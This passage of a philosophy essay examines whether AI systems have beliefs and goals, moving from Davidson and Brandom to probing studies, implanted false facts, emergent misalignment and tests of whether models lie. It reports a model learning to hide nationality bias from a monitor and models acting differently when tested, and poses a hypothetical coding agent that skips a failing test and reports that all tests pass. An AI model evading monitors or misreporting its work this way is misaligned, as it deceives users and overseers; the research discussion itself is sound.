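The main argument doesn't depend on the dog example, but it does require a clear meaning for "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to others, which most developmental psychologists think children can't do until about four. Yet children of two and three say that they want the green monkey or that they think the ball is under the bed. They seem to have beliefs before they have the concept, so the second step is false. If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, as some researchers think, the third step is false instead.

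On a less demanding reading, a creature needs only to understand that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Davidson treated surprise as the sign of this understanding. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that creatures can be surprised without language.

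Davidson could reply that these infants aren't surprised in his sense. A self-service till also detects a mismatch when a bag weighs less than it should, and it has no concept of belief. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't use surprise to test whether an infant has the concept unless we already know the answer.

*Animals, thoughts and concepts* also finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing, and defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts. This view fits the dog, which can't have thoughts about bank presidents but can go to the door because it thinks its master is there. If the view is right, a creature can be moved by reasons without being able to give any.

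### Keeping score

Robert Brandom agrees with Davidson that belief requires language, but he starts from what people do when they talk to one another. Roden sets out this account in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* before criticising it. Brandom treats an assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. If Anna tells Ben that it is raining, she commits herself to what follows, such as that the washing on the line is getting wet. She is entitled to her claim if she has just looked outside, but not if she is guessing.

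Entitlement matters because other people reason from what they hear. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which applies Brandom's idea to language models, points out that readers will treat an overconfident claim as a sound premise. The conclusions they draw from it will then be poorly supported too, and nobody will ever hold the original speaker to account for them.

A trained parrot might say "red" whenever it sees something red, but a child who says "That's red" can also work out that the thing is coloured. According to Brandom, only the child has made a claim, because a claim gets its content from the inferences that speakers may make to and from it.

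He calls keeping track of one another's commitments and entitlements "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means having to do with what someone must or may do. Roden's example is a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper. With Anna as the speaker and Ben as the scorekeeper, it might go like this:

1. Anna says that Spiderman is climbing the building. Ben counts her as committed to this claim and, since she can see the costume, as entitled to it.
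2. Ben knows that Spiderman is Peter Parker, so he concludes that Peter Parker is climbing the building. He doesn't count Anna as entitled to say this, because she doesn't know who Spiderman is.
3. A reliable friend tells Anna. Ben now counts her as entitled to the claim about Peter Parker, and would object if she denied it.
4. The climber turns out to be a stuntman. Ben withdraws Anna's entitlement to both claims and expects her to take them back.

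At the second step, Anna and Ben draw different conclusions from the same sentence. Because of such differences, Brandom thinks that a sentence's meaning can vary with the speaker's other commitments, and that understanding people involves keeping a separate score for each of them. On this account, having a belief is less like having a sentence in one's head than like owing someone ten pounds, which nobody could discover by examining the debtor's brain.

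### Borrowed meaning

A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Brandom thinks that a frog catching flies and a robot finding its way through a maze also have only derived intentionality, though Dennett would count both as believers. Their states are about flies or walls only to someone interpreting them. But not all intentionality can be derived, since there would then be no interpreters to derive it from. Some creatures must have original intentionality, and Brandom thinks these are the ones that can assess reasons, their own and other people's.

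A follower of Dretske would object that frogs were tracking flies long before there was anyone to interpret them. Brandom agrees that animals respond reliably to their surroundings, but denies that such responses have the kind of content that a claim has.

On Brandom's view, machines also have only derived intentionality until they can hold themselves and others to norms. The rules of his game of giving and asking for reasons determine what a speaker may or must do next, and speakers can break them, whereas a program determines what a computer will do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that they produce candidate moves in the game while people keep the score and decide what standing each move has.

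A language model can, however, produce a sentence that looks like scorekeeping, such as "That contradicts what you said earlier". *Asymmetric Communication* would presumably call this another candidate move, but it would then need to explain what more a person does when she says the same thing. One answer is that she takes on commitments of her own. Suppose a program tells Anna that Lima is the capital of Chile, admits its mistake when she corrects it, and tells Ben the same thing the next morning. The program didn't really retract the claim to Anna, because it went on making it. If it stopped making the claim, warned the people it had misled and challenged other programs that repeated the mistake, it would be hard to say what more a person would do. Brandom's standard concerns what the participants do, so it doesn't exclude machines in principle.

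### What successors would have to be like

If every agent must be able to answer for what it does, we already know something about any agents that might succeed us. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism. It holds that all agents must meet certain conditions, which we can work out because we are agents and know that we are. Daryl Wennemann, for example, thinks that an agent must be able to justify its actions by reasons and norms that it shares with a community. If he is right, our successors might be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would still be social and would probably talk.

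Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, the view that we could find out what posthuman agents are like only by making some or becoming posthuman ourselves. He is right that knowing we are agents doesn't tell us what all agents must be like. A woman who knows that she can swim can't conclude that every swimmer has arms. She would need an account of swimming that showed why arms were necessary. If Brandom's theory works, it is such an account of agency, so Roden has to show that it doesn't work.

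### Who keeps the first score

Ben can't keep score unless some moves are correct and others are mistakes. Brandom denies that norms are facts that exist independently of what people do. Following Saul Kripke, he also denies that they are just regularities in people's behaviour. Suppose Anna has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers don't show which rule she was following. Brandom thinks the answers she is disposed to give in future don't show this either, because she may be disposed to make mistakes.

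He himself thinks that norms exist because creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. Since speakers evolved from animals that couldn't speak, he needs to explain how this could begin without language. One of his models is a ticket-taker who admits people with tickets and turns away those without. By responding differently to the two groups, the ticket-taker gives ticket holders the right to enter.

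Roden replies, following Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi, that Kripke's problem arises again for the ticket-taker. If he has let in several people with tickets, all born within five miles, his behaviour fits the rule that ticket holders may enter, but also the rule that only ticket holders born within five miles may enter. It even fits the rule that nobody may enter, if he keeps breaking it. We could settle which rule he follows by supposing that he judges ticket holders to be entitled to enter, but such a judgement already has content, which is what Brandom wanted to explain.

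A defender could say that the real norm is the one a competent interpreter would find in the ticket-taker's behaviour. Roden thinks this is the most plausible repair, but it presupposes an interpreter and doesn't explain what makes anyone competent to be one. Brandom had made the same complaint about Dennett. If we don't know what interpreters must be like, we can't say which creatures they could understand, so we can't use the theory to set limits on possible agents.

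This is a good reply to anyone who wants to rule out strange successors in advance, but it does less damage to what Brandom says about people. We can say that coins are money because people accept them, even if we can't explain how anyone came to accept the first coin. Brandom did take on the harder task of explaining how the practice began, since he said that creatures with language "did not arise by magic". But even if he failed, Anna may still have commitments when she speaks. Other theories face Kripke's problem too, since a representationalist has to explain why a state in Anna's head means "plus" rather than "quus".

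### Agents nobody could recognise

Roden's alternative requires only that an agent have some functional autonomy, meaning that it can keep itself going. By this standard the dog and the frog are agents, although neither can justify anything it does. A posthuman could have more functional autonomy than we do and still be unable to answer to any shared norm.

This has the advantage of separating acting from answering for one's acts, but it demands so little that even Dretske's magnetic bacteria would count as agents, and an agent might not act for reasons in any sense.

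Roden doubts that hyperplastic agents would meet even this standard. He presents the dilemma as an argument between two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastic agents are agents even though we couldn't recognise them, so the concept of an agent must cover more things than we can recognise as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd and says that to be an agent is to be recognisable as one, so these things aren't agents. Roden thinks that siding with Charybdis leaves us saying only that agents are whatever we call agents, which doesn't help us think about a future without us.

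Scylla's view isn't absurd in itself, since Neptune was a planet before anyone could recognise it as one. But we can say what Neptune had in common with the known planets, which is that it orbited the Sun. Once Roden gives up self-maintenance, he can't say what an unrecognisable agent has in common with a dog. This is also a problem for his definition of posthumans, which used agency to exclude abandoned phones. He accepts that he no longer has a criterion for when something has become posthuman.

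The dilemma is less serious if the recogniser need not be a creature like us. Roden says elsewhere that creatures like us couldn't interpret hyperplastic agents, but he doesn't say that nothing could. We might also recognise an agent without interpreting it. If something removed every obstacle to redesigning itself, however we varied the obstacles, we would have some reason to call it an agent before we knew whether it believed anything. It still might not be able to make a promise or take responsibility for breaking one. Someone who reserves "agent" for things that can do this should also deny that infants and dogs are agents.

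### Where the demand for consistency stops

In the draft book *A Life Hack with a Future*, Millgram (2026) suggests what people gain by holding one another to one important norm, consistency. Suppose Anna believes that a restaurant serving only local food can't be a chain, and Ben believes that any successful restaurant can become one. They disagree, but so far neither has to change their mind. If Anna believes both things, she is inconsistent and has to do something about it. Millgram proposes that one of the main functions of a self is to mark the limits within which we demand consistency.

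He thinks we make this demand because it gets people to figure things out. Someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs may check her sources, run an experiment or change her concepts. We can't demand that everybody's beliefs be consistent with everyone else's, because checking them would take far too much computation. Even within one self, most of the demands have exceptions. Someone with a plane ticket to Bologna and a train ticket from there to Reggio Emilia should expect to arrive by evening, unless there is a strike, or she has forgotten her passport, or something else happens that nobody thought to list.

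On this account, a self is a device that people have applied to human animals, and they could therefore change its limits or apply it to something else. Millgram wonders whether a person's self might include her electronics, with software checking their contents for consistency. He also asks whether AI agents should have selves, and says that it is too early to know. One reason for doubt is an argument by the AI researcher Richard Sutton that progress in AI comes from greater computing power, which keeps producing better results than methods copied from human problem-solving. People need techniques such as checking for consistency because they can't double the size of their brains every year and a half, but machines may not need them.

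Whether or not selves would help machines to think, people who rely on machines have a reason to demand consistency from them, but they would have to decide what that demand applies to. Suppose two copies of the same assistant give Anna and Ben opposite advice about the same tax rule. If the copies are separate, like two accountants, they merely disagree, but if they make up one self, it has contradicted itself and must withdraw some of its advice. The code doesn't determine which description is right. Anna and Ben might do better to hold the company that runs the assistant responsible, since a company is already a legal person and can pay for its mistakes.

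An assistant that corrected its contradictions and stood by the corrections would be answerable to reasons in at least a limited way. But, like the press officer, it might produce a consistent defence of a decision it had reached for other reasons or in some other way. To find out, someone would have to investigate how it reached the decision.

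## Evidence of beliefs and goals in current AI systems

Researchers can check claims about a language model's reasons more directly than claims about a person's, because they can read and change every number in the model. The hard part is working out which of those numbers, if any, amount to a belief, a goal or a reason.

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits a prompt, the text it is given, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each list. From the final list, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so after "New Orleans is in" it should give "Louisiana" a high probability. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to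 the prompt and repeats. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, slightly adjusting its weights, the numbers that control these calculations, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Then they fine-tune it, usually by rewarding answers that people rate highly. After that the weights normally stay fixed.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model might keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. Some critics conclude that such a model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. The paper replies that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection similarly rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so.

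### Four criteria for a belief

Ben can find out how confident Anna is that it will rain by offering her a bet. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria for calling it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** What it marks as true should mostly be true, at least on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
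- **Coherence.** The marks should be logically consistent and shouldn't change when someone rewords a sentence. They should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the marks should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the marks, in the way one uses beliefs, to work out what to say.

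A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Like Davidson's interpreter, researchers should start with obvious matters rather than questions such as monetary policy. Uniformity partly serves the researchers. A model that stored truths about cities and truths about numbers differently might still keep track of both, but nobody could tell from its representations what it thought about a new subject.

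### How a probe works

The usual way to look for such marks is with a linear probe, a small separate program that sees a model's activations but never the sentence that produced them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on four models. Their main one has 32 layers and represents each token in each layer by 4,096 numbers. The procedure goes like this:

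1. Collect many sentences that are known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Give each sentence to the model and record the 4,096 numbers at the final full stop in one layer. By then the model has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the average of all these lists from each one.
4. Find 4,096 weights that give true sentences a high total and false ones a low total, when one multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.
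5. Try the probe on sentences it hasn't seen.

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total *z* into a probability that the sentence is true. If there were only two numbers per token, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1, a sentence with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 2.5 and a probability of about 92%. A sentence with activations −1 and 1 would get a total of −3 and a probability of about 5%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

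Early probes were less accurate than they first appeared. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for their probes, but their sentences included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

Poulis and colleagues investigated why this happens. A probe trained on simple statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer it sorted negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring true ones below false ones. Perhaps it was detecting whether a city and a country go together, regardless of the "not". In the seventh layer, a direction that reverses for negated sentences accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while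 a general direction that works for both kinds of sentence accounted for only about 10%. By the twelfth layer each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more.

This suggests that the model works out something closer to truth as it processes a sentence. But the truth direction was reliable mainly for recalling facts. For arithmetic, or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, it appeared only in later layers, and probes carried over poorly to problems that needed several steps. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. This is a modest result by the criterion of uniformity.

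### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe may detect information that the model itself doesn't use. In the same way, a detective may be able to tell from the mud on Ben's boots where he has been walking, though Ben doesn't use the mud to find his way home. Training rewards the probe for finding any pattern that goes with truth, but doesn't test whether the model's later layers use that pattern.

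To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see what happens. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network they had trained to play the board game Othello. They could use a probe to detect from the network's activations whether there was a black piece on a given square. When they changed the activations so that the probe would detect a white piece instead, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square, which showed that it was using the information.

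It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other internal states, such as its aims. Knowing more truths would help a model whether it aims to inform people or to deceive them. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with simple cases. For example, researchers could push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, that is some evidence that it had been using the representation as a belief.

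Even then, the representation might stand for something other than truth, such as what most people online accept. The two nearly always agree on sentences that researchers can label with confidence, but they differ on disputed questions, where there are no agreed labels to test a probe against.

### A log of thoughts

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to discover a system's propositional attitudes, not just the concepts it is using. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the complete proposition isn't enough either, since expecting a war is different from having one as a goal.

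Chalmers calls this aim propositional interpretability, and his long-term challenge is "thought logging". A thought logger would use the full computational details of a system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to keep a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also show which earlier attitudes were the reasons for later ones. He counts even a thermostat's goal of 70 degrees as an attitude in a broad sense, so the project doesn't depend on whether machines have minds.

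Existing methods do parts of the task of identifying an AI system's beliefs and goals. An ordinary probe tests a model's activations for one proposition chosen in advance. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. The same year, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a small number of active units. Theirs had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But these units mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions, and only about half of them were interpretable, as judged by the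 model itself. Neither approach has an obvious way to find goals.

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, objects that there may be no unique log to find. If interpretivism is true, incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of even complete internal data. For example, one log of the chess program that gets its queen out early might list a desire to win and a belief that early queen moves help, while another might list a desire to get the queen out and a belief that it will win anyway.

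Researchers could distinguish these two logs by changing the program's estimates so that early queen moves appeared to lose, then checking whether it still made them. Internal access therefore rules out some logs that would fit ordinary play. It can't distinguish logs that imply the same behavior under every possible intervention, but someone who only wanted to predict what the program would do could use any of them. The objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to learn from a log what a system really thinks.

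### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Another way to look for beliefs is to try to change one. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer had a large effect. When the researchers altered that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also began advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change worked in only one direction. Other researchers found that the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called".

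Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more thoroughly whether a model had absorbed a false claim. They tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible, such as a report that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: stating the claim in a prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

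The researchers first tested how widely the models applied each claim. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue with it over four rounds.

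Weight editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually both used the claim and defended it, sometimes by trying to persuade the other model of its mistake. Their internal representations of plausible implanted claims also resembled those of things they had learned normally. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well and were represented differently inside the model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

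These results may make the models look more decided than they were, because another language model judged most answers and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. Still, it is hard to dismiss a claim as parroting when it affects an oven's code and a bakery's budget.

### Network A revisited

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if memory works like Network A, it contains no separate beliefs. The Othello network seems to show that not all neural networks work that way. Its information about one square has content, affects the next move, and can change while its information about the other squares stays roughly the same. But this information, like the patterns in Network A's hidden units, exists only while the network is processing something, so it isn't a lasting belief.

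The evidence is more mixed for stored facts. Meng and colleagues could change what a model said about one landmark, which would have been hard to do with Network A. But the change seems to have been narrower than a change of belief, since a person who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could name it when asked for a tower in Rome. Slocum and colleagues implanted something broader, but their method was less selective. They had to mix in as much ordinary web text as invented text to stop the model from bringing up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions.

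Language models therefore aren't just large versions of Network A, since analysis can separate at least some of what they store. But the parts it separates don't correspond neatly to the propositions we would use to describe a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks beliefs must be fully separate can still doubt that these models have them.

### Consistent choices

Researchers have found fewer ways to look for desires than beliefs inside a model, so they mostly study what it chooses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's stated preferences fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a score so that the model always prefers the higher-scoring one. No such function fits a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

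This test is harder to pass than simply having a utility function of some kind, which even a lectern has, because one score per outcome must account for the choice between each pair of outcomes. With 100 outcomes, 100 scores would have to account for 4,950 choices. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and takes this as a sign that they are forming values of their own.

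Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) concluded in *Randomness, Not Representation* that surveys are an unreliable way to find out which culture's values a model shares. They tested three assumptions behind studies that use such surveys: that the result reflects the model rather than the design of the survey, that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

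The two findings could both be true, because they concern different kinds of question. But averaging can also make unstable choices look coherent. If a model always picks the first option, and a researcher presents every pair in both orders and averages the results, the model will seem indifferent between all the outcomes, which is coherent. To show that a model has a preference, a researcher would want to see it choose the same outcome under different wordings and orders, and act accordingly in tasks other than answering questions.

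### The reasons a model gives

Many models now write out a series of intermediate steps in plain English, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that these steps often give false accounts of why a model reached its answer, so they are not a reliable log of its thoughts. Chalmers adds that the steps are probably incomplete, since they may leave out much of what affected the model.

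*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case that shows how a model's stated reasons can differ from its actual ones. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model used each summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. Anyone who read a summary would see reasons for refusing the loan, but not that the applicant's nationality had made the summary harsher.

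Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities than that it was hiding its prejudice from the monitor. Testing this would require varying the situation, for example by making it clear to the model that no monitor was present. Its behavior should then change if it had been planning to avoid detection, but not necessarily if it was acting on reflex.

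A chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs it to do the task. Smith and colleagues say that the models of 2025 struggled to carry out complicated deceptive plans without writing them down, so people could often detect the plans by reading the steps. They warn that later models might do more of this reasoning without writing it down. The criterion of use also applies here. If changing a written step changes the answer, the step helped produce it, though other things may have influenced it too.

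### Retraining a mind

When developers retrain a model, they alter it at the level of its weights. They can record exactly how each weight changes, but they have no law for predicting what the model will then seem to believe or want. Their position is something like that of Roden's hyperplastic agent, though on a much smaller scale.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this narrow training could make a model broadly "misaligned", meaning that its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society went against what its developers wanted. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they hadn't just lost their safety training.

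Other researchers then produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in three families of models. A very simple change to the weights, called a "rank-1 adapter", could be enough. It changes a table of weights by multiplying one list of numbers by another. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, 8,192 numbers determine how nearly 17 million weights change.

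Nobody predicted the broad effect by studying the new weights. But after asking the retrained models some questions, people could describe the change in ordinary terms, much as they might say that a colleague had become malicious. This counts against the idea that if a change is made without using psychological laws, an observer can't say anything psychological about the result. A hyperplastic agent could run much the same test on a copy of itself.

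They may also be able to learn some rough rules. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing worse answers than others. The activations that a question produced before the narrow training gave some indication of how the model would answer it afterwards. Davidson allowed for this kind of imprecise link between the physical and the psychological, and here it carried over from the old weights to the new ones.

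The models kept the same overall design and didn't go on rewriting themselves, so the case doesn't show that such rules would survive a thousand larger changes. The psychological description was also coarse, because "malicious" describes a character without specifying what the model believes about any particular person or what it is trying to achieve. Perhaps the model had no malicious aims and had only learned to play a villain.

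### Believing and playing a part

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same difficulty in tests of whether models lie. In one test, they told the model that it was a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There had been a breach, and the President asked whether everything was secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The model may have been playing a character, as an actor does on stage, rather than lying.

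When asked to guess who would write prompts like those in this test, Gemini often answered "an AI safety researcher". After a follow-up message telling it to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as a Google model. This suggests it had treated the scene as fiction, although asking a model about a scene's realism may itself make it notice that the scene is unrealistic.

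A different prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. This time, getting Gemini to drop the identity was very hard. Smith and colleagues considered whether it was just obeying instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the plainer prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

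An observer can usually work out what a dog believes from its behaviour by assuming that it wants food, safety or company. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A false answer might come from a true belief and an aim to mislead, from a false belief and an aim to inform, or from playing a character. People usually catch a human liar by finding that she acts against what she says, but a model that only converses produces nothing except words. Models that also run programs or send emails provide better evidence, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

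The tests with implanted facts help distinguish belief from role-play. Prompted models gave up the false claim under pressure, as an actor might, while most models trained on documents maintained it. But Smith and colleagues point out that an implanted belief can still depend on context, and that a very committed actor would also stay in character.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers have relied too much on looking inside models. They draw on Michael Bratman's 1992 distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and build her whole case on it without believing it. Within the trial, her acceptance is consistent with the rest of what she says and guides what she does. A similar state in a language model could meet most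 or all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, and it would be hard to distinguish from a belief using a probe.

Telling belief from acceptance requires looking at behavior in other situations. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same whatever is at stake, whereas an acceptance varies with practical circumstances. Outside court, for example, the barrister probably wouldn't trust her client with her own savings. Friedman and Duede propose testing models similarly, by varying their training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation they can see.

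They compare this with a criticism of neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues made in 2017. Nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Biologists first observed birds flying, and could then ask what feathers contribute. Likewise, to learn what a part of a model does, researchers should first find out how the whole model behaves in many settings.

Friedman and Duede give the example of an experiment that Jiayi Geng and colleagues reported in 2025. Geng's team asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. The models then debated the question or read about it, and answered again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede point out that these shifts matter to anyone who relies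 on such a model for long conversations, whether or not the model has beliefs.

Their case has become stronger as models have gained more ways to act. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because models could do little except produce text, but many can now search the web, write and run code, and send emails. The example of the model with the inverse cube law also supports their case. Someone who had given it only physics problems would have said it believed the law, but not someone who had only asked it to criticise texts.

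But behavioural evidence has limits, which Friedman and Duede partly concede. They accept that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. In that case, more tests may only show how the model behaves when tested. Researchers would then have good reason to look inside the model, for instance to see whether it represents the situation as a test and whether removing that representation changes its behaviour.

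## How artificial systems should be described

Suppose Ben asks a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for editing files and running programs, to speed up a payroll program. After the agent's changes, 39 of the program's 40 tests pass, but the one that checks the pay of people who join mid-month fails. The agent marks that test to be skipped, runs the others, and sends Ben a message saying that all the tests pass.

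Suppose Ben tells Anna that a software agent knew a test had failed and tried to hide it. Anna could ask whether this is true, which depends on whether the agent has beliefs and desires. She could also ask whether the description helps Ben predict what the agent will do next, or whether people ought to talk about software this way, given what listeners will conclude. The answers can differ, since Ben's description could help him predict the agent's behaviour even if the agent has no beliefs. And even if chatbots have desires, it could be unwise to say so to someone who is falling in love with one.

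### Representations and goals

Most accounts of belief require some mixture of inner representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is strong evidence that language models have the representations, but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all:

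- The system's inner states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They came to carry this information through a selective process, as animals' senses did through evolution.

The Othello network meets the first two conditions, since a probe could read the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and changing those activations changed its moves. It learned only from lists of moves, and its training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, yet it played those games just as well. That would be hard to explain if it had only memorised games. For the last condition, Goldstein and Levinstein point to training, which keeps whatever changes to the weights improve the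 model's predictions.

Some critics say that a system trained on text alone can't represent the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about. Goldstein and Levinstein take no firm position on the octopus but point out that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now also take in images, so the objection doesn't apply to them in its original form.

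Grace Helton argued that nobody has a belief unless they could change it in response to strong evidence. This suggests a different objection, because a model's weights stay fixed after training. But a model can take account of new information within a conversation, so her argument shows at most that what the weights store isn't belief. The coding agent learned of the failed test during its session with Ben, so the argument doesn't rule out that it believes the test failed.

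Dispositions to act are harder to establish. Writing text can be a way of acting, as it is for people who do most of their work by email, and coding agents also break a job into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give several reasons for doubt. The user's prompt sets the agent's goals, a typical session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and training leaves a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority. They think the most serious problem may be that a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

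A goal that comes from someone else still seems to be a goal. Ben may want to speed up the payroll program only because his manager asked him to, but he does want to. Developers can also give an agent a memory. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of sentences recording its goals and observations. A program feeds the most relevant sentences to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. The paper concludes that on almost all the main theories, agents like this can have beliefs and desires. But a memory doesn't remove the problem of instability. If rewording one sentence in the file would have made the agent forget about the party, it is doubtful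 that the agent wanted to hold one.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to this problem. Perhaps each session is a separate agent, so a model asked for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday is two agents, and only Tuesday's wants to win at chess. Or perhaps one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different outputs, some of which don't express what the model believes. For Ben, the first reply means that whatever the agent wanted ended with the session, while the second means that he should expect similar messages next week. But almost any output could be an attempt to please somebody, so anyone who proposes this goal needs to say what the model would do without it.

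### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers have made the question harder than it is. They start from simple observations, such as that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add links between mental states:

1. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it.
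2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Anything that answers a question performs an action.
4. Anything that performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.

With a few more links of this kind, they conclude that language models are complete cognitive agents, with minds much like ours.

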